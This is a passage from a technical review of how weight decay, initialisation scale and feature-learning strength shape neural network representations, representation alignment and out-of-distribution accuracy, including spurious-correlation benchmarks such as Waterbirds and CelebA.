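Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose that training brings three properties of a layer into line with each other. Suppose the layer receives signals q and produces h = Wq. Let g be minus the gradient of the loss with respect to h, so that moving h along g reduces the loss fastest. Writing E for an average over training examples, the three matrices to compare are

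H = E[hhᵀ], G = E[ggᵀ] and WWᵀ

H describes the directions that the representation uses, G the directions that affect the loss, and WWᵀ the directions in which the weights produce large signals. According to the canonical representation hypothesis, all three matrices are proportional to each other after training, as are the three corresponding matrices for the layer's incoming signals. This gives six pairwise relations, three on each side of the layer. Ziyin and colleagues score each pair by the correlation between the entries of the two matrices, which is 1 when they are exactly proportional.

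Their explanation is a balance between gradient noise and weight decay. One step of SGD on a single example changes W by η(gqᵀ − λW), so it changes h for that example by η(‖q‖²g − λh). Assume that ‖q‖² is about the same for every example, and call its average N. Towards the end of training, the representation has settled, so the average change in hhᵀ is zero. Leaving out very small terms, this means that

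N(E[ghᵀ] + E[hgᵀ]) + ηN²G − 2λH = 0

The first part comes from learning. The second comes from gradient noise, which spreads the representation along directions that affect the loss. The third comes from weight decay, which shrinks the representation in every direction.

At a minimum, the average weight update is also zero, so E[gqᵀ] = λW. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives E[ghᵀ] = λWWᵀ, and the balance becomes

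H = N WWᵀ + (ηN²/2λ) G

The representation is therefore a mixture of the directions the weights favour and those that affect the loss. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if WWᵀ is also constant on average at this minimum, the three matrices are proportional. However, the two conditions together require the weight updates to have no random variation, which SGD with small batches rarely achieves. Ziyin and colleagues give this as a main reason why real layers satisfy the hypothesis only partly.

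In their experiments, the last layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 scored above 0.7 on all six relations early in training. In fully connected networks, stronger weight decay always improved the alignment, and better-aligned layers had lower-rank representations. When decay was weak, only some of the relations held well. The theory predicts this, because the matrices then differ so much in size that training may take impractically long to bring them into proportion.

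Under full alignment, the representation does not vary along directions that have no effect on the training loss. This should help when an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in irrelevant ways, and hurt when a new task depends on something that the training task did not need. Ziyin and colleagues did not test either case.

### Separately trained networks

Two networks can represent the same information with different neurons, so researchers usually compare how the networks relate inputs to one another instead of comparing individual neurons. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. Nearest-neighbour overlap counts how many of an input's closest neighbours in one network are also among its closest neighbours in the other. Interest in these measures grew after Huh and colleagues proposed in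 2024 that large models develop similar representations even when their architectures and data differ (the Platonic representation hypothesis).

Random initial weights are one reason why networks might disagree. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, study this with two training examples whose representations start close together. They split the network into an encoder, which turns inputs into hidden representations, and a decoder, which turns those into outputs. Let E₀ and D₀ be the factors by which the untrained encoder and decoder stretch the difference between the two examples. If the inputs are a distance X apart, the labels are a distance Y apart, and both parts learn at the same speed, the squared distance between the trained representations is

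A/2 + √(A²/4 + X²Y²), where A = (E₀² − D₀²)X²

The random starting values enter only through A, which plays the same role as the imbalance δ in a linear neuron. When the initial weights are large, A dominates. When they are small, A nearly vanishes and the squared distance approaches XY, which depends only on the data. The formula gives the following distances for inputs that are a distance of 1 apart:

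| E₀ | D₀ | Final distance if labels differ by 1 | Final distance if labels are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.85 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0 |

With large initial weights, the distance between examples with different labels differs by a factor of eight between the two starting points. Making the initial weights ten times smaller cuts this difference to 4% and brings examples with the same label close together from either starting point.

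Van Rossem and Saxe tested this on the XOR task, which has four examples and two labels. In a 20-layer network, small initial weights made the representations of examples with the same label merge, while large initial weights kept them apart. A two-layer network with small initial weights merged only one of the two pairs, which fits the theory's assumption that the network is very flexible. On MNIST, the predicted distances correlated with the measured ones at 0.70, or at 0.51 when pairs of the same digit were excluded. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory from two examples to large datasets.

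Small initial weights make representations more reproducible, but not necessarily correct. In one experiment by van Rossem and Saxe, a network had to report either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on a context signal. With small initial weights, the representation in each context lost the position that the network did not have to report. Their theory gives no reason to expect a misleading clue to disappear in the same way if it matches the training labels.

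### Why weight decay can make networks disagree

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) considers two deep linear networks that receive the same inputs, multiplied by a different invertible matrix for each network. It calls two layers perfectly aligned if the dot products between representations are the same in both, up to a constant factor. Most solutions that minimise the loss lack this property, because multiplying one layer by any invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves the network's output unchanged but alters the representation between them.

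They prove that SGD noise selects aligned solutions. For small learning rates, training with SGD is approximately the same as minimising

average loss + η × average squared gradient

Among solutions with equal loss, this favours those with the smallest gradients, in which every layer of one network is perfectly aligned with every layer of another, even if the networks differ in width and depth. Weight decay instead favours the solutions with the smallest weights, and these depend on which version of the inputs the network received.

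For example, suppose two linear networks with two layers each must output (x₁, x₂). Network A receives (x₁, x₂), and network B receives (4x₁, x₂). Weight decay makes each network split the required scaling equally between its layers, so B's first layer halves 4x₁ to 2x₁ and its second layer halves it again. Up to rotation, A's hidden representation is (x₁, x₂) and B's is (2x₁, x₂), and no rotation or overall rescaling turns one into the other. With SGD noise in place of weight decay, B's first layer would undo the whole fourfold scaling, and the two representations would match.

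This is consistent with van Rossem and Saxe's finding that small initial weights make representations agree, because the two results concern different sources of disagreement. Small initial weights remove differences caused by the random start. In Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks, weight decay does too, since its solution does not depend on the initial weights. The remaining difference between A and B comes from their data, and van Rossem and Saxe's formula also predicts this difference. For network B, two inputs that differ by 1 in x₁ are 4 apart and their labels are 1 apart, so with tiny initial weights the hidden distance is √(4 × 1) = 2, the same as under weight decay.

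The theorem is also compatible with the canonical representation hypothesis, in which weight decay improves alignment between matrices within one layer. The theorem instead compares two networks.

A and B compute exactly the same function despite their different hidden representations, so they give the same answer for every pair (x₁, x₂), including pairs far outside the training data. In this model, at least, alignment between networks does not affect OOD accuracy.

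### A representation that explains success on new symbols

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) links representation to generalisation much more closely. It trains networks to decide whether two symbols are the same. Each symbol is a random vector with d entries. Training uses only L different symbols and the test uses new ones, so a network cannot succeed by memorising the training symbols. The new symbols come from the same distribution as the training symbols, so the test measures generalisation to unseen symbols, not to a different kind of input.

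Four ReLU neurons are enough to solve the task. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sums of the entries of the two symbols. The network's output can then be

|s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|

where a positive output means "same". Two neurons produce each absolute value. For the first, the weights on the two symbols are parallel, meaning that they point in the same direction. For the second, they are antiparallel, meaning that they point in opposite directions. If the symbols are the same, the second part cancels and the output is positive, whatever the symbol is. If they differ, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and over 99% for ρ = 100.

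Tong and Pehlevan found that two-layer networks in the rich regime learn this structure. After training, the weights on the two symbols were nearly parallel in neurons with positive outgoing weights and nearly antiparallel in those with negative ones, and the negative weights were generally larger. Lazy networks showed only a faint version of the pattern. A theorem supports the result for a simplified network with squared activations and fixed outgoing weights. For ReLU networks, a less rigorous argument predicts a test accuracy of

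1/2 + (1/2) Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 91% for three training symbols, 97% for five and over 99.9% for ten. The formula does not contain d, and in simulations the size of the symbols made no difference to rich networks.

For infinitely wide lazy networks, Tong and Pehlevan prove that the test error is at most of order exp(−L/d²), where L is the number of symbols and d is their size. Keeping this bound constant requires L to grow in proportion to d², so doubling the size of the symbols may require four times as many of them. Lazy networks could need fewer symbols, since this is only an upper bound, but the simulations were consistent with the predicted growth.

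They also tested rich and lazy networks on images:

| Task | Test on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do two blocks contain the same bit pattern? | New patterns | Rich networks needed fewer training patterns, and larger images did not affect them |
| Are two shapes made of five squares the same, allowing for rotation? | New shapes | Rich networks needed fewer training shapes, but lost some accuracy on larger images |
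| Do two CIFAR-100 photographs show the same class? | New classes | Richer networks generally did better, but the richest did worst |

The photograph task used features from a network already trained on ImageNet. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that the richest network overfitted its limited training data. They found that rich networks had weights resembling the parallel and antiparallel pattern on all three tasks, so this structure may not be enough for good accuracy on natural images.

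These experiments varied the strength of feature learning by changing a multiplier on the network's output, and left the size of the initial weights unchanged. The laziest network's multiplier was 100,000 times that of the richest, which in a two-layer ReLU network is equivalent to initial weights about 316 times larger. The richest setting was a common scheme for training in the rich regime, so the study shows a disadvantage of lazy training more than a benefit of unusually small weights.

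In the symbol task, the parallel and antiparallel weights contribute to good OOD performance because they guarantee the correct answer for any pair of equal symbols, seen or unseen. But recognising them as a good sign requires knowing the rule, so they are of little use for predicting performance when the rule is unknown.

### Do alignment scores predict OOD accuracy?

General-purpose alignment scores can be computed without knowing the rule, but they have predicted OOD accuracy less well than ordinary validation accuracy has. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, using 48 image networks and collections that show the same classes in several styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each test left one style out of the training data. The scores measure how similarly a single network processes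 the different training styles, not how similar the networks are to each other. The next table gives the rank correlation of each score with accuracy on the missing style, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the networks. RSA and SVCCA are two other standard ways of comparing representations.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
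| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Validation accuracy on the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Circuit score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Similarity scores such as CKA can miss differences in how networks behave. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that CKA, RSA and SVCCA depend only on the representations themselves, so two networks with identical hidden representations get a perfect score even if their later layers produce different answers. In a comparison of ImageNet networks, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) found that global similarity measures gave higher scores to images on which the networks disagreed than to those on which they agreed. Only a measure based on the ten nearest neighbours gave the disagreements slightly lower scores.

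*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) separates alignment between networks into shared information about the inputs, biases of each model and noise from limited training data. Subtracting each model's average representation and normalising the result consistently raised alignment, although this adds no knowledge to either model. Alignment was also higher for common words than for rare ones, so a high score on familiar inputs may overstate how well networks agree on unfamiliar ones. The paper also cites recent work in which the link between CKA and model performance disappeared after controlling for width and depth.

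Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids some of these problems and is useful for other purposes. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), it predicted with a score of 0.82 how well researchers could connect image and text models, compared with 0.34 for CKA. Neither result concerns OOD accuracy. The type of shift also matters. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues found in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) that the geometry of the training classes predicted accuracy on new classes, but ID accuracy was the best predictor for corrupted images.

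The circuit score is the strongest evidence that something inside a network can predict OOD accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues define a network's circuit for a class as the neurons and connections it uses for that class. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. Its correlation with OOD accuracy was still between 0.91 and 0.95 among networks with the same architecture, so its advantage does not come only from telling good architectures from bad ones. However, their proof that the score ranks networks correctly assumes that networks with higher OOD accuracy have higher scores, which they checked only by experiment. The comparison of 48 networks also included just one non-zero weight decay strength, 0.0001, and did not vary the initialisation scale, so it is unknown whether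 the score would detect a change in OOD accuracy caused by smaller initial weights or stronger decay.

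## Misleading correlations and rare groups

Small initial weights and strong weight decay both favour simple solutions, but the simplest way to fit a training set may rely on a spurious feature, which matches the label in most training examples but has no bearing on what the label means. Researchers check whether a network relies on such a feature by testing the network on the rare examples where the feature and the label disagree.

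### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the best-known test, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land.

| Group | Training images | Share |
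|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% |

A classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% on these images, but it would get every image in the two rare groups wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, would be 0%. The test set contains more of the rare combinations so that accuracy on them can be measured properly. When Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training data, so the average measures ID performance.

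They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The network has to recognise blond hair, and gender is the spurious feature because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

### Strong decay with and without attention to rare groups

Sagawa and colleagues compared two ways of training a pretrained ResNet-50 image network. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the group that currently has the highest loss and requires a group label for every training image. They trained with the default L2 coefficient of 0.0001 and then with a much stronger one, 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

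| Data and method | L2 penalty | Average test accuracy | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | Default | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | Strong | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | Default | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | Strong | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, ordinary | Default | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
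| CelebA, ordinary | Strong | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| CelebA, group DRO | Default | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, group DRO | Strong | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With group DRO, the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points on Waterbirds and 46 points on CelebA, and lowered average accuracy by only about one point. With ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy slightly on CelebA and by almost 40 points on Waterbirds.

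A simpler alternative to group DRO is reweighting, which makes every group count equally in training. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and the training time for each method, and their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with reweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. Protecting rare groups lowered average accuracy from 97.0% with ordinary training to 95.1% with reweighting and 93.5% with group DRO.

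These gains are hard to attribute to weight decay itself. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty, they also had to lower the learning rate, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. Stopping training after a single pass through the data worked about as well as the strong penalty, with group DRO reaching worst-group accuracies of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a language task, a stronger penalty did not help BERT, but stopping early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. In each of the successful runs, the network did not fit all its training examples.

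### Why a perfect fit cancels reweighting

Suppose a rule based on the bird is right for 90% of the images in every group, while a rule based on the background is right for 95% overall. A large network can learn either rule and memorise the exceptions. Both solutions then fit every training image, and giving the rare groups more weight in the training loss changes nothing because the network already classifies their training images correctly.

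If strong decay prevents memorisation, the weight given to each group in training affects which rule the model learns. Ordinary training favours the background rule, which is right 95% of the time, over the bird rule, which is right 90% of the time. When all four groups count equally, the background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, so training favours the bird rule, which is still 90% accurate. This explains why strong decay helps with group DRO and does harm under ordinary training.

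The usual classification loss never reaches zero, so reweighting could still somewhat influence a network that classifies everything correctly. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) addresses this case for logistic regression. When a linear model can separate the training classes, shrinking the L2 penalty to zero brings its solution towards the same maximum-margin classifier whatever the group weights.

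They also varied the penalty from 10⁻⁹ to 100 in a Waterbirds classifier with 10,000 fixed random features. Reweighted models were most accurate on the worst group when the penalty was strong enough to prevent a perfect fit, although their average accuracy fell. Ordinary models did badly on the worst group at every penalty strength.

Discarding images from the larger groups until all groups were equal in size gave good worst-group accuracy across most strengths of weight decay, so strong decay is not necessary if the training data are balanced. On CelebA, a large network trained this way reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% with 3.4% of the training data.

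### When the simplest solution is the misleading one

The 2020 paper also shows how a preference for small weights can itself make a model rely on the spurious feature. In the paper's setup, each example has one core feature that reflects the true label, one spurious feature and many noise features. The noise differs between examples, so the model can use it to memorise individual examples.

A simplified version shows what memorising costs. Let the chosen feature be +1 or −1 with a weight of 1, and require every example to score at least 1 in favour of its correct label. An example on which the feature is wrong scores −1, so the noise weights must add 2. If the noise vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, this adds 2² = 4 to the sum of squared weights. With k exceptions, the total is

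1 + 4k

Fitting 1,000 examples using the background, which is wrong for 50 of them, requires a squared weight norm of 201. Using the bird feature, which is wrong for 100, requires 401. The solution with the smaller weights therefore uses the background, even though the bird feature is more reliable in the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this result in which the model can combine the features. If the spurious feature has very little noise and at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority groups, a model with enough noise features misclassifies at least two-thirds of the worst group. Without noise features, a reweighted model can keep worst-group error below one quarter. These conditions are extreme, but the result shows that the simpler solution can be wrong even when the data contain counterexamples.

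Shah and colleagues raised this objection to simple solutions in 2020, arguing that simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple features first, can make networks ignore the more complex features that define the task. A recent proof, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), studies a network whose true task is XOR, meaning whether two binary inputs differ. The spurious feature competes with the true one and eventually suppresses it when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

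*Feature Contamination* (2024) reports that networks learn features unrelated to the label alongside the useful ones, and that the unrelated features harm accuracy on OOD data even without a misleading correlation. Rebalancing the groups may not fix this, because there is no correlation to break.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show that weight decay can create reliance on a spurious feature where there would otherwise be none. They study linear regression with an L2 penalty. In the simplest case, a core feature and a spurious feature both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited training data, their formula gives

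core weight = (1 + λ − ρ²) / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

spurious weight = ρλ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.9, the weights are:

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious weight relative to core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Without a penalty, the regression finds the true rule because the two features sometimes disagree in the training data. In the earlier two-feature example they never disagreed, so the data could not determine the rule. The penalty is smaller when the weight is spread over both features, so adding it shifts some weight onto the spurious feature. As the penalty grows, the spurious weight first rises and then falls, but it falls only because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. Relative to the core weight, it keeps rising.

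With noisy labels and limited data, some penalty usually improves in-distribution performance. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and uncorrelated core inputs, the best penalty for in-distribution performance lies in the range where increasing the penalty still increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning weight decay on ordinary validation data can therefore make a model worse on rare groups.

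Turning off weight decay does not always stop a network from relying on a spurious feature. A two-layer ReLU network trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks still relied substantially on the spurious feature when the penalty was almost zero. Bombari and Mondelli base their explanation on networks with fixed random features, which behave like a penalised linear model even when the penalty strength λ is zero.

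### What the features contain

A network can learn the right features and still have poor accuracy on rare groups. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) froze a trained network and retrained only its last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each group. For networks trained in the ordinary way, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA. The networks had already learned the core features, but their original last layers gave too much weight to the spurious ones.

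They then varied weight decay from 0 to 0.01 in ordinary training. On CelebA, networks trained without decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best. After the last layer was retrained, the same networks had the highest. Decay had improved how the last layer used the features rather than the features themselves. Decay seemed necessary for learning good features on only one of the four image datasets, a collection of satellite images.

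The weight decay coefficients in this sweep are well below the 0.1 and 1.0 used in the 2019 study, but the learning rate was much higher, starting at 0.003 instead of 0.00001. At the largest coefficient in the sweep, decay therefore shrank the weights at least as quickly as in the 2019 study, although the penalty was much weaker relative to the training loss.

Izmailov and colleagues tested much stronger weight decay on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are spuriously correlated with contradiction. The networks started from pretrained weights and trained with AdamW. In the next table, the second column is estimated from exp(−ηλT) using their training schedule. The last two columns give worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer, first for the real task and then for detecting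 the negation words.

| λ | Pretrained weight remaining | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Real task, retrained | Negation words, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82.3% | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 72% | 81.4% | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 38% | 74.5% | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 4% | 63.5% | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| 0, random start | – | 59.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% | 94.9% |

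As the decay strength λ rises from 0 to 3, the spurious feature becomes easier to read from the network and the real task becomes harder to read. At λ = 10, both are harder to read, and accuracy on the real task is about as low as in a network without pretraining. A likely reason for the pattern up to λ = 3 is that strong decay erases what the network learned in pretraining, and a simple cue such as a negation word is easy to relearn from the task data. When a network is trained from scratch, by contrast, decay erases only random values.

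Waterbirds has the related weakness that most of the features come from pretraining, so it can show little about how weight decay affects feature learning. A pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% once Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer.

### Little recent evidence

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary weight decay under this kind of shift. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Elastic Representation* that regularisation has not been thoroughly explored as a remedy for spurious correlations. As a baseline for their own method, they ran ordinary training with weight decay on the last layer, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on CelebA. Elsewhere they quote published figures of 70.0% and 45.0% for ordinary training.

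The Waterbirds gain is weak evidence because the baseline comes from other studies, and such baselines vary widely. For ordinary training on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% in the 2019 study but is quoted as 62.6% in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Average accuracy on Waterbirds was also about 7 points lower with weight decay than in the published baseline.

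Wen and colleagues' own method penalises the network's final representation instead of its weights. A nuclear-norm penalty, which favours low rank, scored 78.8% on Waterbirds and 44.1% on CelebA, no better than weight decay. Also penalising the representation's overall size raised the scores to 79.8% and 52.6%. Wen and colleagues argue that favouring low rank alone can discard useful features that overlap, such as a bird's wing when its head is enough to identify it.

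Weight decay looks more helpful in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which tests methods that use masks to mark the parts of an input the network should ignore. For several of these methods, how little the network relied on spurious features depended more on the strength of weight decay than on the number of masks. Another method was unaffected by decay. As in the experiments with group DRO, training used extra information about what the networks should avoid, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of decay in ordinary training.

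No one appears to have tested the initialisation scale under these shifts. One obstacle is that the usual image and language experiments start from pretrained weights, so there is no random scale to vary. CelebA would be a better place to start than Waterbirds, because Izmailov and colleagues found that a randomly initialised ResNet-50 came much closer to the pretrained ones on CelebA. Such a test would need to report training accuracy in each group, because small initial weights can slow learning, and an ordinary network that stops training before it has fitted the rare groups can do very badly on them. In the 2019 study, worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one pass through Waterbirds.

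## Where stronger feature learning reduces accuracy

Smaller initial weights can reduce accuracy even when the training data contain no misleading clue. A network biased towards general rules is slow to learn exceptions, and one that keeps only the features its training task needs may lack features that a different task needs.

### Exceptions take longer to learn

To measure how exceptions affect training time, Zhang and colleagues changed the answers for some pairs of letters in their earlier task with four letter operations. Both orders of a changed pair still gave the same answer, but that answer no longer followed from the two separate operations, so a network had to store it as a special case. The researchers counted the epochs until the training loss fell to 0.05 at several network depths, with nine runs per setting.

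Networks with γ = 0.8 needed more epochs as more pairs broke the rule, while networks with γ = 0.5 needed about the same number regardless. When (a, b) and (b, a) were the only exceptions, networks with small initial weights were also slower to learn (a, a) and (b, b), which obeyed the rule, presumably because a network that represents a and b as separate operations has to reconcile all four pairs.

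This experiment measures learning speed, not final accuracy, but with a fixed training budget the slower network might never learn the exceptions. That would lower ID accuracy if the exceptions are genuine, like irregular verbs, because the test data contain them too. If they are labelling errors, it is better not to learn them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using slow learning to find such errors. They also propose using an external source to look up facts that a network that favours rules fails to memorise.

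### An intermediate optimum on familiar images

Yeom and colleagues tested whether stronger feature learning always improves accuracy on ordinary image classification. They trained VGG19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using three seeds for each combination of output multiplier c and learning rate. They used SGD without momentum, weight decay, data augmentation or a learning rate schedule. They excluded any setting in which a run failed to exceed 99% training accuracy, so rich networks do not score lower merely because they are slow to fit the data.

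Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate feature learning strength in all four networks. In one of the CIFAR-100 comparisons, the best accuracy over all learning rates was 53.57% at the default multiplier (c = 1) and 59.76% at c = 1/16, so tuning the learning rate alone would not have closed the 6-point gap. Accuracy was lower at multipliers below 1/16.

The best setting therefore produced stronger feature learning than the default. These results count against making feature learning as strong as possible, but they also suggest that the usual setting makes it too weak.

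These results are harder to relate to the size of the initial weights. In a network without biases or normalisation layers, c = 1/16 is equivalent to initial weights at 25% of their default size if the network has two layers, and 57% if it has five. This conversion does not apply to the image networks, because their normalisation layers cancel the scale of most of their weights.

Choosing the right strength of feature learning helped more on harder data. Yeom and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of ten dog breeds, and controlled their variety by setting some of the generator's inputs to zero. The best strength outperformed the others by more with 128 active inputs than with 32. On the most varied of these datasets, stopping each run at its lowest validation loss did not change which multiplier was best.

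An accuracy of 60% is low for these networks on CIFAR-100 because the training recipe is minimal. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover adaptive optimisers or data augmentation. Das and colleagues found that a well-tuned recipe made the initialisation scale irrelevant on CIFAR-10, so part of the 6-point gain could disappear in ordinary practice.

### Over-alignment and overfitting

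Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a two-layer ReLU network that has to separate two classes. An input from class y (+1 or −1) is

x = y s + ν z

where s is a signal direction of length 1, z is random noise in d dimensions and ν is the noise level. The best possible classifier checks which side of zero s · x falls on, and its error is Φ(−1/ν), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

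The network does not know s. As in other networks with small initial weights, its neurons first turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, and only then grow. With n examples in the class, the noise in this average has length of about ν√(d/n), so the angle φ between the average and s satisfies

tan φ ≈ ν√(d/n)

Yeom and colleagues prove that the neurons' learned direction lies in a cone around the average, and that the cone narrows as α, the factor that multiplies the initial weights, shrinks. They then split the network's error beyond the unavoidable Φ(−1/ν) into two parts.

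Over-alignment is the extra error of the best direction inside the cone. If v is that direction, it equals

Φ(−(v · s)/ν) − Φ(−1/ν)

Over-alignment is zero when the cone is wide enough to contain s, but a narrow cone contains only directions close to the noisy average, and even the best of these differs from s.

Overfitting is the further error that arises because the network may not find the best direction in the cone. Its upper bound is

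K × [5.01 × sin ω × h + L + S]

Here ω is the largest angle between s and any direction in the cone, L is the training loss when training stops, and S is a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The factor h = √(d/n) × (ν√(d/n) + ν + 1) is larger when there are fewer examples per dimension, and K = 2(1 + e)/(ν√(2π)) depends only on the noise level. Only sin ω depends on the initial weights, and it grows as the cone widens because a wider cone includes directions farther from s.

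For example, let ν = 0.5 and d = n = 100, so that φ is 26.6 degrees and the unavoidable error is 2.3%:

| Initial weights | Half-angle of the cone | Over-alignment (percentage points) | sin ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0° | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| Small | 10° | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Larger | 30° | 0 | 0.83 |

Smaller initial weights reduce the possible overfitting but increase over-alignment, so the best size can lie in between.

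The bound gives the direction of each effect but not its size. In this example, the overfitting bound is above 26, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. A minimum in the upper bound also does not prove that the error has one. Yeom and colleagues' simulation with 50 examples in 128 dimensions gives more direct evidence of a minimum, because the measured error was U-shaped. The theory also assumes that any two training examples point in broadly similar directions if they share a class and broadly opposite directions if they don't, a condition the simulation did not impose.

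Over-alignment comes from having too few examples. As n grows relative to d, the class average approaches s, φ goes to zero, and so does the best α. Differentiating the bound suggests that the best output multiplier should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n² and to 1/width, and Yeom and colleagues found similar trends in five-layer convolutional networks. Smaller initial weights should therefore be safer with plenty of data, at least on ID tests. More data from the training distribution does not remove the problem that arises when the test data come from a different one.

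### New classes suffer before corrupted images

Chou and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at different feature learning strengths, which they controlled with an inverse scale factor on the output. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, kept rising as feature learning strengthened. When they tested the same networks on new classes, using linear probes on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose at first, with good results near a factor of 0.1, and then fell sharply near 1.0.

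A likely reason is that the richest networks discard differences that do not matter for the ten training classes. This does no harm when the images are only noisy or blurred, but a probe for a hundred new classes needs some of those differences.

Chou and colleagues describe the failure through the geometry of the classes. The network's last hidden layer turns the images of each class into a cloud of points, and the clouds are easy to separate if they are small and far apart. The researchers measure this with manifold capacity. They project the clouds at random into fewer and fewer dimensions, and find how many dimensions are needed for a linear classifier to still separate a random split of the classes. Capacity is the number of classes divided by this number of dimensions, and is approximately

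(1 + 1/R²) / D

The radius R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and the dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. If D is 10, raising R from 1 to 2 lowers the capacity from 0.2 to 0.125. Centre-axis alignment is a separate measure of how closely the variation within one class points towards the centre of another.

In the richest VGG-11 networks, the CIFAR-100 class clouds had a larger radius and higher centre-axis alignment. In ResNet-18, the main change was that the clouds had a higher dimension. The same drop in accuracy can therefore accompany different geometric changes. These measures describe the failure more than they explain it, because capacity measures how well a linear classifier can separate the classes, and a linear probe is a linear classifier.

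### Why specialised features fail on another task

*Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2025) shows how specialisation causes this kind of failure in a model simple enough to solve. A deep linear network first learns a source task, y = b₁ · x, and is then given a target task, y = b₂ · x, where b₁ and b₂ are unit vectors at an angle θ to each other. The inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, so only the rule relating y to x changes.

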